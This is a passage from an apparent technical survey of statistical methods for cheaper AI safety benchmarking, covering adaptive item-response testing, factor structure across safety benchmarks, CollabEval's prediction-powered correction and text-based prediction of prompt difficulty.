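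At θ = 0.75, prompt 3, which was the least informative of the four, is now the most informative of those left. The predicted failure rate is 82%, and the model does fail. Because we expected this, the estimate falls only slightly, to 0.61, with a standard error of 0.63. A safe reply would have raised it to 1.39. We send prompt 1 next, and a safe reply gives θ = 0.74 with a standard error of 0.60. We can also use this estimate to predict results on prompts we never sent, such as a 7% failure rate on prompt 4.

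Three replies still leave a lot of uncertainty. Halving the standard error again, to 0.3, requires total information of about 10, and no prompt can contribute more than a²/4. That means at least eleven prompts with a = 2, or 41 with a = 1, so adaptive testing saves the most when a benchmark contains a few very sharp prompts. The loop leaves most of the new model's row empty, but these gaps need not bias the estimate, because each choice of prompt depends only on replies already recorded.

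Spagliardi and colleagues took their procedure from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which applied it to tests of capability. On HellaSwag, one of those tests, the most informative items changed drastically as a simulated model's ability rose from −7 to +7. But a fixed short test gives models at every level the same prompts.

### Ten chosen prompts against ten random ones

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models at random 20 times, each time fitting the 2PL to three quarters of them and trying the short tests on the rest. For comparison, they drew 100 random sets of prompts of each size. They converted the results of both kinds of test into predicted full scores in the same way, using a curve fitted on the same three quarters of the models, so any difference comes from the choice of prompts.

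With about ten prompts, adaptive selection estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than random selection. The adaptive rankings of the held-out models correlated at 0.92–0.94 with the full rankings. The advantage in error shrank to 4–21% at 25 prompts, and by 50 prompts, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

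Spagliardi and colleagues saw a similar convergence on AIR-Bench 2024, a large benchmark of policy violations. They explain that only a few prompts are very informative, and adaptive testing soon uses them up. Adaptive testing's reliance on the 2PL is probably a second cause. The full score is a plain average over all prompts, and a random sample estimates that average whether or not the 2PL is right. An adaptive sample is deliberately unrepresentative, so its errors depend on how well the 2PL fits, and sending more prompts doesn't necessarily remove them.

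Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built fixed tests of 25 prompts for groups of related benchmarks. On a score from 0 to 1, the typical error in the group about refusing harmful requests was 0.047 with the fixed test and 0.062 with random prompts. The errors were 0.041 and 0.048 for truthfulness, and 0.065 and 0.067 for contextual harm, where the improvement hardly justifies the effort of building a fixed test.

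Using ten prompts instead of HarmBench's 296 or OR-Bench-Hard's 1,318 reduces the number of prompts a new model must answer by 97–99%, but well over a hundred other models must first have answered every prompt. Alibaba's Qwen family supplied 36 of the 192 models, so a held-out Qwen model would typically have had about 26 relatives among the models used for fitting. The test therefore resembles predicting results for a new release from a known developer, a case that Zhang and colleagues' three tests left out. It is weaker evidence about a developer's first model.

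The short tests also reused replies already counted in the full score. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected replies again from the same services, a median of 2.8% of verdicts changed on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA, where the judge applies a sensitive cut-off. A short test with fresh replies would have this noise in addition to the reported error.

### Six prompts instead of 5,694

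Spagliardi and colleagues also compared rankings instead of scores. In each of 70–100 random splits, they held out ten models, ranked them by a short test, and computed the Spearman correlation with their ranking by full score. The table gives the number of prompts at which adaptive testing first reached a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen prompts.

| Benchmark | Models | All prompts | Prompts used | Adaptive | Random |
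|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic red-team prompts | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

This cuts the number of prompts by 99.9% on AIR-Bench and by 80–95% on the Anthropic prompts, SimpleSafetyTests and WMDP. But a correlation of 0.90 is a fairly loose standard for ranking ten models. Swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on puts every model one place off and still gives 0.94. Six prompts can also cover at most six of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories, so they can rank the models without showing which categories each one fails in.

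On HarmBench, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear gain from choosing prompts adaptively, while Spagliardi and colleagues found none. The studies differ in ways that could matter. The HELM version of HarmBench has 400 prompts, 100 of which ask for copyrighted text. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 prompts, which suggests they left those 100 out. They also had more models to fit with, and measured error in the score as well as in rank.

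Adaptive testing did worse on SafetyBench. It led at 19 prompts, with 0.71 against 0.46 for random prompts, but random prompts reached 0.90 at about 556 prompts, while adaptive testing was still at 0.82 after 3,000. A fixed selection required to cover four bands of difficulty scored 0.91 at 3,000 prompts, which suggests that the unrestricted selection had become too narrow. With ten models held out, only 19 models remained for estimating two parameters for each of 11,435 prompts.

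### Prompts that look sharper than they are

An adaptive test favours prompts with high estimated discrimination, because a prompt's information grows with the square of its discrimination. When the estimates come from a small table, some prompts can score high by luck, and the test tends to select those prompts. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, describe this as the usual hazard of selecting a best subset from estimates that contain error, and propose cross-validation as a check.

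In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' split-half test, the sharpest AdvBench prompts kept 28% of their estimated discrimination without priors and 68% with them. A prompt's peak information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so even at the point where these prompts are most informative, they provide only about 8% and 46% of the expected information. A standard error computed from the inflated discrimination values is therefore too small, and a test that stops at a chosen precision would stop too early.

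Testing on held-out models guards the main results against this, because a prompt that only appeared to separate models well will not help rank models that played no part in choosing it. Any such mistakes have already lowered the reported 18–34% gain. Diagnostics from a single fit lack this protection. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest predicting the benefit of adaptive testing from the relative spread of a benchmark's fitted discriminations, and they acknowledge exceptions. SimpleSafetyTests has the smallest spread of the six but gains a lot. SafetyBench has one of the largest spreads, but with only 29 models in the table, noise alone could produce much of it.

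More models would reduce the noise, but discrimination may not be a stable property of a prompt. Dhar and colleagues found that discriminations agreed as poorly across languages on MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, as on maths problems. They conclude that discrimination reflects surface features of the wording. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that fitted item parameters describe a prompt relative to the models tested, so testers will probably need to refit them as new models replace old ones.

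### Sixty-seven models above 95%

HELM replayed the Anthropic prompts to 77 models, and 67 of them answered more than 95% of the prompts safely. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that the fitted θs of these 67 models still range from 1.19 to 6.06, and that two models with safe shares of 0.957 and 0.999 can be nearly five units apart. They present this spread as extra resolution among the safest models.

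Most of the difference between θ and the raw score is a change of scale. Safe shares of 0.957 and 0.999 mean 43 failures and one failure in 1,000 prompts, so the raw counts already distinguish the two models. Log-odds stretch differences near the ends of the scale, so these models are 3.8 apart in log-odds, while models at 50% and 54.2% are only 0.17 apart. Under the Rasch model, θ would just be the failure count on another scale, because every model faced the same prompts. The 2PL adds weights, but on every benchmark its ranking correlates at 0.97 or more with the ranking by raw score.

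The spread in fitted scores is more reliable when it rests on more failures. The gap between 43 failures and one is far too large to be due to chance. Near the top, a model with three failures and a model with one are about 1.1 apart in log-odds, a full unit of θ if a is about 1. Yet two equally robust models that each average two failures per 1,000 would often produce that result. A single wrong verdict from the judge could also change the order. The fitted scores therefore separate the nearly perfect models from the merely good ones, but they can't rank the nearly perfect ones.

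The prior also distorts the top of the scale. By the update equation above, when failures are weighted by discrimination, the total predicted at the fitted θ exceeds the observed total by θ. For a model at θ = 6.06, with discriminations around 2, the fit would predict about three more failures than the testers saw. If they saw one, it would predict about four.

Adaptive testing can't do much for such models without harder prompts. At θ = 6, a prompt with a = 2 and b = 2 has a failure rate of 0.03% and information of about 0.001, out of a possible 1. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used a later HELM Safety release with 81 models and set aside the Anthropic prompts and two other sets because almost every model passed almost every prompt. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) had to drop 1,685 of 20,986 test items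 because every generative model gave the same answer, and a large share of the dropped items were safety items.

### One factor or three

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis to examine whether a model that is robust on one benchmark is robust on the others. They analyzed the eight θs, one per benchmark, of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explains 47% of the variance, two explain 69% and three explain 77%.

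They call the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (a set of stylistically disguised harmful requests) are at one end and OR-Bench-Hard is at the other, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer form a truthfulness factor, which is almost uncorrelated with strictness (0.01). AdvBench and Health-ORSC form a contextual harm factor, which correlates with strictness at 0.65.

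The contextual-harm factor is the least certain. The researchers consider only "at least two" factors a robust conclusion, and some of their criteria favour two over three. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, which looks for particular wording in the reply. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, so what it shares with Health-ORSC may partly be the way models phrase a refusal.

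A fit to the individual prompts supports the same conclusion. Dividing the reported log-likelihoods for held-out models by the 677,370 cells gives a log loss of 0.416 with one factor, 0.394 with two, 0.384 with three and 0.380 with four, so the gains are small after the second factor. These figures measure how well the fit accounts for each held-out model's whole pattern of replies.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found one dominant factor on MultiJail. The two results are compatible because MultiJail mostly tests whether models refuse, and a single judge scored all the replies. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues would probably also have found one factor if they had kept only HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, whose θs correlate at 0.89. The second factor appears when the table includes questions about truth, where a strict model has no particular advantage.

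Harmless prompts can share a factor with harmful ones if they are given the opposite sign. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ranked models by their average score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then estimated that ranking from 25 adaptively chosen prompts. The estimate had a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking when they used the scores as published, and 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that refusing always counted in the same direction. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal raised the correlation with 25 *random* prompts from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any of their selection methods achieved. The reversed average is easier to estimate because it measures strictness consistently, but it would be a poor measure of which model is better because it rewards refusing harmless requests.

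### From a score to single replies

Recovering a benchmark's score is easier than predicting which prompts a model will fail, because errors on single prompts partly cancel in the average. Neither study reports how well ten replies from a new model predict its results on the remaining prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues compared predicted and observed failure rates for each prompt and found errors of at most 0.04, but they averaged over the models used in the fit and say this is not a held-out calibration test. The studies also don't test whether a benchmark score predicts safety in ordinary use.

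Stewart and colleagues did hide single replies, but for models and prompts that had other visible results. They used HELM's HarmBench results for 81 models and 398 prompts, and counted a reply as safe only if two AI judges both gave it the top mark. They then hid a random fifth of the verdicts, and did this five times. Predicting the overall failure rate of 33% for every model-prompt pair would give a log loss of about 0.63.

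| Fitted model | Log loss on hidden replies |
|---|---|
| Rasch, one θ | 0.330 |
| 2PL, one θ | 0.470 |
| 2PL, two to ten learned factors | 0.282–0.287 |
| Rasch, one θ per prompt type | 0.263 |
| 2PL, one θ per prompt type | 0.258 |

The additive rule, in the first row, removes about half of the loss. Giving each model three θs, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text, removes a fifth of what remains. Letting discriminations vary as well barely reduces the loss further. HarmBench's existing labels for the three prompt types also did better than factors learned from the table, probably because 81 models are too few to learn factors well.

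The result for the 2PL with one θ is more likely a failure of the fitting procedure than evidence for the Rasch model. Rasch is a special case of the 2PL, so a proper maximum-likelihood fit of the 2PL could not have a higher training log loss than Rasch. But the reported AIC values, which combine fit and number of parameters, imply a training log loss of about 0.47 for the 2PL and 0.31 for Rasch. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted their 2PL with the same software, though with different settings.

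The copyright prompts account for much of the need for several θs. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, and much less on its willingness to refuse. Without those prompts, separating direct from contextual requests lowered the 2PL's log loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. So even a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse can need a second factor if some of them also test memory.

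A single θ also missed differences between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall θ, Stewart and colleagues found 13 prompts on which one developer's models did reliably better than the other's. When they matched models on the θ for the relevant prompt type, only one such prompt remained. They caution that the type-specific θs may have absorbed real differences between the developers.

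Person-fit statistics test one model at a time for the same kind of misfit, flagging a pattern of failures that would be improbable at any single level of robustness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extra cautious on only some HarmBench prompts, and a person-fit statistic flagged 80–100% of those runs at a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the extra caution applied to every prompt, because such a model looks much like an ordinary one with a higher θ.

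## CollabEval: matrix completion that corrects its own errors

Adaptive tests need fewer prompts because they rely on the 2PL, so their estimates are less accurate where the 2PL fits badly. The average over a random sample of prompts doesn't depend on the 2PL, but it is noisy. CollabEval, which Fisch and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind and Google Research, keeps the random sample and uses the rest of the table only to reduce the noise. It estimates a new model's average over all the prompts, with a confidence interval that stays valid in large samples even if the predictions for the empty cells are poor.

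### Filling the table

Testers have already run the anchor models on most of the prompts, and they run the new target model on a small random share. The default completion algorithm then uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to fill the gaps. SVD splits a full table into simple tables that add up to it, ordered by how much of it each accounts for. Keeping only the first r gives the closest approximation of rank r.

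An SVD needs a full table, so the algorithm starts by filling each model's empty cells with its average score. It computes the rank-1 approximation and replaces the filled-in values with the approximated ones, leaving the observed scores unchanged. It then repeats this at ranks 2, 4, 8 and 16, running rank 16 four times. Unlike IRT, it works on the scores directly rather than on log-odds, so a predicted failure rate can fall below 0 or above 1. This does little harm here because CollabEval only uses the predictions in averages.

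Because the algorithm does not change tested cells, comparing its output with the verdicts would show no errors. Fisch and colleagues therefore divide the prompts they tried on any target model into ten random groups, or folds. They hide the target models' verdicts on one fold, complete the table from everything else, and keep the predictions for the hidden cells. They repeat this for each fold, so every tested cell gets a prediction made without its own verdict. An untested cell gets the average of its ten predictions.

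### The correction

If the predictions were right, their average over all the prompts would be the answer. The tested prompts show how wrong they are, so we add the average error found there:

estimate = predicted mean on all prompts + (observed mean − predicted mean on tested prompts)

Rearranging the terms gives

estimate = observed mean − (predicted mean on tested prompts − predicted mean on all prompts)

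Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts. Testers draw 100 at random, and the new model fails 16 of them. The predicted failure rate averages 10% on those 100 prompts and 12% on the whole pool, so the estimate is 16 − (10 − 12) = 18%. Judging by the anchor models, the sampled prompts are 2 points less likely to cause a failure than the pool as a whole, so the observed 16% is a little low. Correcting the predictions gives the same estimate. They were 6 points too low on the tested prompts, and adding 6 points to their 12% average for the pool gives 18%.

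Naive imputation, which fills in the untested cells with predictions, gives a different answer. Adding the 110 failures predicted among the 900 untested prompts to the 16 observed failures gives 126 in 1,000, or 12.6%. This method uses the 100 trials only to fill their own cells, without correcting the other 900 for the prediction error found in those trials. If the predictions are also 6 points too low on the untested prompts, the pool contains another 54 failures, for a total of 180. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this kind of correction in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They also computed intervals that treated the predictions as real outcomes, and those intervals missed the true value in every one of their applications.

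The corrected estimate is unbiased because the tested prompts are drawn at random from the pool. Whatever the completion predicts, its average prediction over the tested prompts has the same expected value as its average over the pool. The bracket therefore has an expected value of zero, and subtracting it from the observed mean adds no bias. If the completion predicted 50% for every prompt, the bracket would be exactly zero and the estimate would equal the observed mean of 16%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

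This argument depends on the folds. Without them, the "predictions" on the tested prompts would be the verdicts themselves, with a mean of 16%. The mean of the filled table would be about 12.6%, so the formula would return 16 − (16 − 12.6) = 12.6%, the same as naive imputation. The folds come from *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which uses them to avoid reserving part of the scarce labelled data for training. With folds, every verdict helps both to train the predictor and to correct it.

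Song and colleagues used housing prices to measure how skipping this step affects interval coverage. They trained a predictor on 2,000 locations and used 1,000 of the same locations to correct it. Their nominal 90% intervals covered three of the four regression coefficients only 47–54% of the time. When they corrected the predictor with locations outside its training set, coverage for those three was 88–94%.

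### When the correction helps

Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, but they can make it noisier, because the bracket varies from one draw to the next. Fisch and colleagues therefore multiply the bracket by a weight λ, the covariance of predictions and verdicts divided by the variance of the predictions. If predictions and verdicts are unrelated, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the ordinary mean. With λ = 0.5, the estimate in the example would be 17%.

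In large samples, the weighted estimate is never less precise than the ordinary mean, but in small samples the noise in λ can make it less precise. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the correction helps only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trials. This threshold is 0.10 for 100 trials and 0.35 for ten.

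The variance formula in Fisch and colleagues' proofs also shows how much the correction can help. If ρ is the correlation between predictions and verdicts across prompts, and testers have tried n of N prompts, then

$$\frac{\text{width of the CollabEval interval}}{\text{width of the ordinary interval}} = \sqrt{1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\rho^2}$$

For 16 failures in 100 trials, the ordinary 90% interval runs from about 10% to 22%. With ρ = 0.63 and a tenth of the prompts tested, CollabEval's interval is 20% narrower, so when centered on 18% it runs from about 13% to 23%. Random testing alone would need about 56% more trials to narrow the interval this much.

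When failures are rare, even perfect predictions may not reach a high ρ. Suppose a model fails on half of the prompts 2% of the time and on the other half 10% of the time, with one reply per prompt. Knowing each prompt's rate exactly would narrow the interval by only 1.3%, because most of the variation in verdicts is due to chance. If the same 6% average came from a tenth of the prompts failing at 51% and the rest at 1%, the interval would narrow by 20%. CollabEval can therefore help with red-team prompts if failures are concentrated on a few of them. Failure rates do vary a great deal across the prompts in MultiJail.

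### Five benchmarks, none of them for safety

Fisch and colleagues tested CollabEval on five collections of scores: AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions), MMLU (exam questions), AQA (answers that must be supported by evidence), WMT24++ (translation into 55 languages) and SWE-bench (repairing software). None contains red-team data. The number of anchor models ranged from about ten on SWE-bench to 204 on AlpacaEval. They had the complete scores, so they could hide most of a target model's row and compare the estimate with the true average. They repeated this on 10,000 resampled sets of prompts.

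The nominal 90% intervals covered the true average close to 90% of the time. With half the prompts tested, coverage on individual datasets ranged from 88.1% to 91.6% across various numbers of folds. Naive imputation did not maintain coverage, and its squared error was sometimes larger than that of the ordinary mean.

At small test shares, the intervals were on average over 20% narrower than ordinary ones, and over 30% narrower on AQA. CollabEval also needed only about 45% of the labels to match the precision of the ordinary mean with 60%. By the formula above, these results imply a correlation of roughly two thirds between predictions and scores. This reduction of a quarter in the labels needed is not directly comparable to the 80–99.9% that Spagliardi and colleagues reported for adaptive tests, because they compared their tests with the whole benchmark, while Fisch and colleagues compared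 CollabEval with a random sample of equal precision.

A simple baseline uses a prompt's average score over the anchor models as its prediction and applies the same kind of correction. This is close to the prompt average that beat IRT when Zhang and colleagues hid a whole model family. CollabEval reduced the squared error more than this baseline did, so matrix completion improved on prompt averages once the target model had some trials of its own.

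Fisch and colleagues also swapped in other completion methods, with half of the prompts tested. The table gives the reduction in interval width.

| Completion method | MMLU | SWE-bench | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1.7% | 5.9% | not applicable |
| Iterative SVD | 10.6% | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| Nuclear norm minimisation | 9.5% | 10.6% | 10.2% |
| Neural network | 15.0% | 11.2% | 13.5% |

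Nuclear norm minimisation penalises the overall size of the factors instead of fixing their number. The neural network predicts the target's score on a prompt from the anchors' scores on it, and its results varied more between datasets at small test shares. The 2PL applies only to the two datasets with right-or-wrong scores, and it did worst on both. Its result on MMLU may be a poor guide to how it would do on safety prompts, because MMLU is multiple-choice, several of the target models were small, and a 2PL has no term for lucky guesses.

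More factors did help. The average reduction was 7.6% with the SVD limited to rank 1, 12.5% at rank 16, and 13.0% at rank 32. On SWE-bench, with only 12 systems in the table, the gain from rank 1 to rank 32 was 1.5 points.

The choice of anchors affected precision but not coverage. Larger anchor sets gave narrower intervals, and even small ones helped somewhat. Among sets of equal size, randomly chosen anchors worked slightly better than the highest-scoring ones, and the lowest-scoring ones worked worst. This gives a lab that keeps results only from its best models a mild reason to keep results from a more varied set.

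To compare two new models, testers should send both the same random prompts. A prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so some of the random error from choosing prompts cancels when the models are compared. With this pairing, CollabEval gave the narrowest intervals for the difference between the models.

### A valid average with useless cells

The guarantee covers a model's average over the distribution the prompts came from, not any single cell. A completion that predicts 12% for every prompt yields a valid interval for the average, even though its AUC is 0.5.

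The correction also leaves errors in individual cells. In the example, the predictions were 6 points too low on average, but some may have been 40 points too low and others too high. Adding 6 points to every cell would fix the average but leave the ranking of the prompts unchanged. Fisch and colleagues don't report how well the completed cells rank the prompts or how well calibrated they are. The implied correlation of two thirds suggests that the predictions are informative, but it is an average over whole rows and doesn't show how accurate they are on a particular prompt.

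If 30 of the 100 random trials concern one category of prompts, testers can apply the same correction within that category, but the interval will be much wider. They can't correct the prediction for a single prompt with no trials, because they have no observed result to compare it with, so its accuracy depends entirely on the matrix completion.

The average also depends on which prompts are in the pool. If red-teamers wrote the 1,000 prompts to provoke failures, the 18% does not carry over to ordinary use.

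### Prompts chosen because they should fail

Fisch and colleagues assume that which cells testers tried is independent of the prompts. Random sampling ensures this, but red-teaming usually violates it.

Suppose the testers picked the same 100 prompts because earlier conversations with the new model had suggested that it would fail them. The figures are as before: 16% observed, 10% predicted on the tested prompts and 12% predicted on all. The anchor models' results don't reflect what the testers learned from those conversations, so the predictions are too low on the prompts they picked. If the predictions for the other 900 are right, the true average is 12.6%, which is the naive answer. CollabEval still reports 18%, because it treats the 6-point error on the chosen prompts as typical of the pool. Its interval of 13–23% excludes the true average, and the testers could not detect the mistake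 from the 100 verdicts.

With the full correction, the error in the estimate is the average prediction error on the tested prompts minus the average prediction error on the whole pool. Selection therefore biases the estimate less when the table can account for it. If testers pick prompts that many anchor models failed, the predictions might average 25% on those prompts and 12% on the pool. A new model that fails 25% of the chosen prompts then gets an estimate of 25 − (25 − 12) = 12%, which is correct if the predictions are equally accurate on the rest. A weight λ below 1 applies only part of this correction. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 18.5%, halfway between the fully corrected estimate and the ordinary mean, which is the estimate most affected by selection.

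Song and colleagues simulated selection on the outcome by making expensive locations two, five or ten times as likely to enter the labelled sample. Every method they tried, including the classical one that ignores predictions, gave biased estimates, and the bias generally grew as the selection got stronger.

A program can safely favor some prompts over others if it picks them at random with known probabilities. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses a factor model to guide the choice, and its correction divides each prediction error by the probability of picking that prompt. A human red-teamer's log contains no such probabilities, and weighting by estimated probabilities instead requires further assumptions.

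An old log can still be useful for a new model because the argument for an unbiased average assumes random sampling only in the new model's row. If testers chose the anchors' prompts selectively, the predictions may be worse and the interval wider, but a fresh random sample from the pool still corrects the predictions.

### Intervals when failures are few

CollabEval's interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many trials approximately follow a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that such intervals are usually far too narrow on small, specialised benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred data points. In red-teaming, the number of failures matters as well as the number of trials.

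The worst case is a sample without any failures. The verdicts then have no variance and no covariance with the predictions, so λ is zero, the estimate is 0%, and CollabEval's formula gives an interval of zero width. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes all 100 prompts in a random sample 37% of the time, so its nominal 90% interval covers the true rate at most 63% of the time. An exact binomial interval for the same result would run from 0% to about 3%. Switching to it loses almost nothing, because the completed table doesn't contribute to the estimate when λ is zero.

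This case will be common, because most models in HELM's table for the Anthropic prompts failed less than 5% of the time, so 100 random trials would typically give fewer than five failures. Fisch and colleagues don't report coverage separately for models with so few failures.

In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) include a test with rare outcomes, estimating the share of frauds among 142,404 card transactions, 223 of which were fraudulent. At the smallest budget, they labelled 2.5% of the transactions, so a random sample contained 5.6 frauds on average. Nominal 95% intervals from random samples covered the true share 92.1% of the time, with or without a correction from predictions. When predictions also guided which transactions to label, coverage fell to between 63% and 82% for the three methods, even though all three adjust for the unequal sampling probabilities.

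Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause is frauds that the predictor confidently classified as honest payments. It gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so guided sampling seldom picked them. A run that misses them underestimates both the share of frauds and the uncertainty of that estimate. In red-teaming, the equivalent would be a prompt that every anchor model answers safely but the new model doesn't. When failures are this rare, a plain random sample is safer.

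## Prompts nobody has tried: predicting difficulty from the text

Adaptive tests and CollabEval both rely on prompts that other models have already answered. A newly written prompt has no such answers, so it has no estimated difficulty. Builders of recommender systems call this the cold-start problem, which they face when nobody has rated a film yet.

The missing answers matter a lot because a prompt's own history is often the best single predictor of failure, as it was among the plain averages in Zhang and colleagues' random test. For a new prompt, only the model's average is available, and we can't use it to tell which of two new prompts is more dangerous.

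*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes how exam boards place new questions in real exams, without counting them towards the score, and estimate their difficulty from the answers. Red-teamers could similarly send every new prompt to a panel of models, but they hope to avoid that expense. The alternative is to predict a prompt's difficulty before sending it, using its category, the most similar tested prompts, or its full text.

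A prompt's category may not help much in predicting its difficulty. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the dialogues from a red-teaming challenge into seven families of attack, with success rates from 9.4% to 17.2%. The odds of failure are only twice as high for the strongest family as for the weakest. Individual prompts can differ far more; for example, the odds of failure are 28 times as high at a 60% failure rate as at 5%.

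### Three neighbours

To find a prompt's neighbours, we first turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists, so we can measure how close two prompts are by comparing their lists.

Suppose a model fails the three tested prompts closest to a new one 5%, 10% and 60% of the time, and we weight them by similarity at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The predicted failure rate is

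$$0.5 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 17.5\%$$

Averaging the log-odds with the same weights gives 11% instead.

More than two thirds of the predicted 17.5% comes from the neighbour with the smallest weight. If the new prompt shares whatever makes that neighbour effective, its true rate may be around 60%. If it doesn't, 5–10% is more likely. The prediction could therefore match the average rate over many such prompts while being wrong for nearly every one.

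A small rewording can make the prediction wrong in two ways. It may shift the embedding without changing how the model responds. If the weights become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the prediction nearly doubles to 33.5%, although the true rate hasn't changed. Or the rewording may change the response while hardly shifting the embedding. An example is the mistranslated car-theft prompt in MultiJail, which has a very large gap τ. It shares a topic and presumably much of its wording with the original, so a neighbour average would probably predict nearly the same rate for both.

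### A regression inside the IRT model

A regression can learn from every prompt in the table instead of three. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues predict a question's difficulty from its embedding with a linear rule. With failure coded as 1,

$$\hat b_j = c + w \cdot e_j, \qquad P(\text{failure}) = \sigma(\hat b_j - \theta_i)$$

Here e is the embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters; w is a list of 4,096 weights; and c is a constant. The researchers call the method amortised calibration because it spreads the work of learning w over all later questions. Predicting a new question's difficulty then requires only its embedding and no replies.

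Truong, Tu and colleagues learn w by putting the linear rule into the Rasch model and fitting both together, so questions with more verdicts have more influence on w. Fitting an ordinary Rasch model first and then regressing its difficulties on the embeddings would give a difficulty estimated from 30 verdicts the same influence as one estimated from 90, unless the regression were weighted. The joint fit uses expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first computes how probable the verdicts are under the current w, averaging over a standard normal distribution of robustness. The second adjusts w to make the recorded verdicts more probable.

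The rule has no term for whatever the text fails to explain, so two prompts with the same embedding must have the same difficulty. We could add one by writing

$$b_j = c + w \cdot e_j + \varepsilon_j$$

where ε has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The text then sets the centre of the prior for each prompt, and trials can move the estimate away from it. Suppose the text predicts b = −2.2 and s is 1. A model with θ = 0 would fail a prompt of exactly that difficulty 10% of the time. If we send the prompt once and the model fails, the best estimate of b rises to −1.4 and the failure rate to 20%.

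The extra term also changes the prediction before any trial. If the true difficulty is one unit higher than predicted, the failure rate is 23%, and if it is one unit lower, the rate is 4%. The upward error raises the rate more than the downward error lowers it, so the average over possible difficulties is about 13%. Putting a predicted difficulty straight into the formula therefore tends to understate the rate of rare failures, even if the difficulty predictions are right on average.

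### Held-out questions from familiar datasets

The published version of the study covers 183 language models and 22 datasets with 78,712 questions, all from HELM. Most of the datasets test capabilities such as mathematics, law or reading. AIR-Bench 2024, with 4,985 prompts (6% of the total) and 41 models, is the only one made up of requests that a safe model should refuse. BBQ tests for social bias, and CivilComments tests whether a model can recognise toxic comments, not whether it would write them.

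The Rasch model reached an AUC of 0.83 on a random fifth of the responses when each question's difficulty was estimated from its own results. Giving each AI model a separate ability for each dataset raised the AUC to 0.87. The 2PL model did no better than Rasch, which Truong, Tu and colleagues attribute to too few AI models. All these results are for known pairs.

For the text-based version, the researchers also split the data by question. They report that its AUC closely matches that of ordinary calibration on both training and test questions, and that embeddings from a Mistral model work about as well. They plot the comparison without listing the scores. This is good evidence that text predicts difficulty within these datasets, but it doesn't include a separate result for the safety prompts.

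They also estimated a model's ability from 50 questions and predicted its answers to 50 others, with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for the model's average score. The second 50 questions were new to the model, but their difficulties came from other models' answers, so this was not a test on new prompts. The average score's AUC had to be 0.50, because it gives the same prediction for all of a model's questions and so can't rank them.

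Good performance on training questions is weak evidence that a predictor like this works. Eighteen of the 22 datasets have fewer questions than the embedding has numbers, so a linear rule fitted to one of them alone could reproduce almost any set of training difficulties. The difficulties are also uncertain. With one reply from each of 41 models, a Rasch difficulty has a standard error of at least 0.34, even if we know every model's θ exactly. According to *BayesAME* (2026), reliable IRT parameters require hundreds or thousands of reference models.

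*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), a study of exam questions, concludes that embeddings may not be enough to classify difficulty accurately, because difficulty also depends on who takes the test. The best approach that asked a language model to judge difficulty reached a weighted kappa of 0.578, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The problem is worse for red-team prompts, because developers can train new models to refuse a prompt, which changes its difficulty but not its text.

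### Relatives on both sides of the split

If we hide random prompts from a dataset, most of them have close relatives in the training data. AIR-Bench's risk categories hold about 16 prompts each in this study, so a hidden prompt typically has a dozen or more relatives there. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, one family supplied 696 dialogues, 51% of the total. If we hid a random fifth of the dialogues, each hidden one from that family would have about 557 relatives in the training data. A predictor can do well on such a test by identifying a prompt's family and predicting the family's average.

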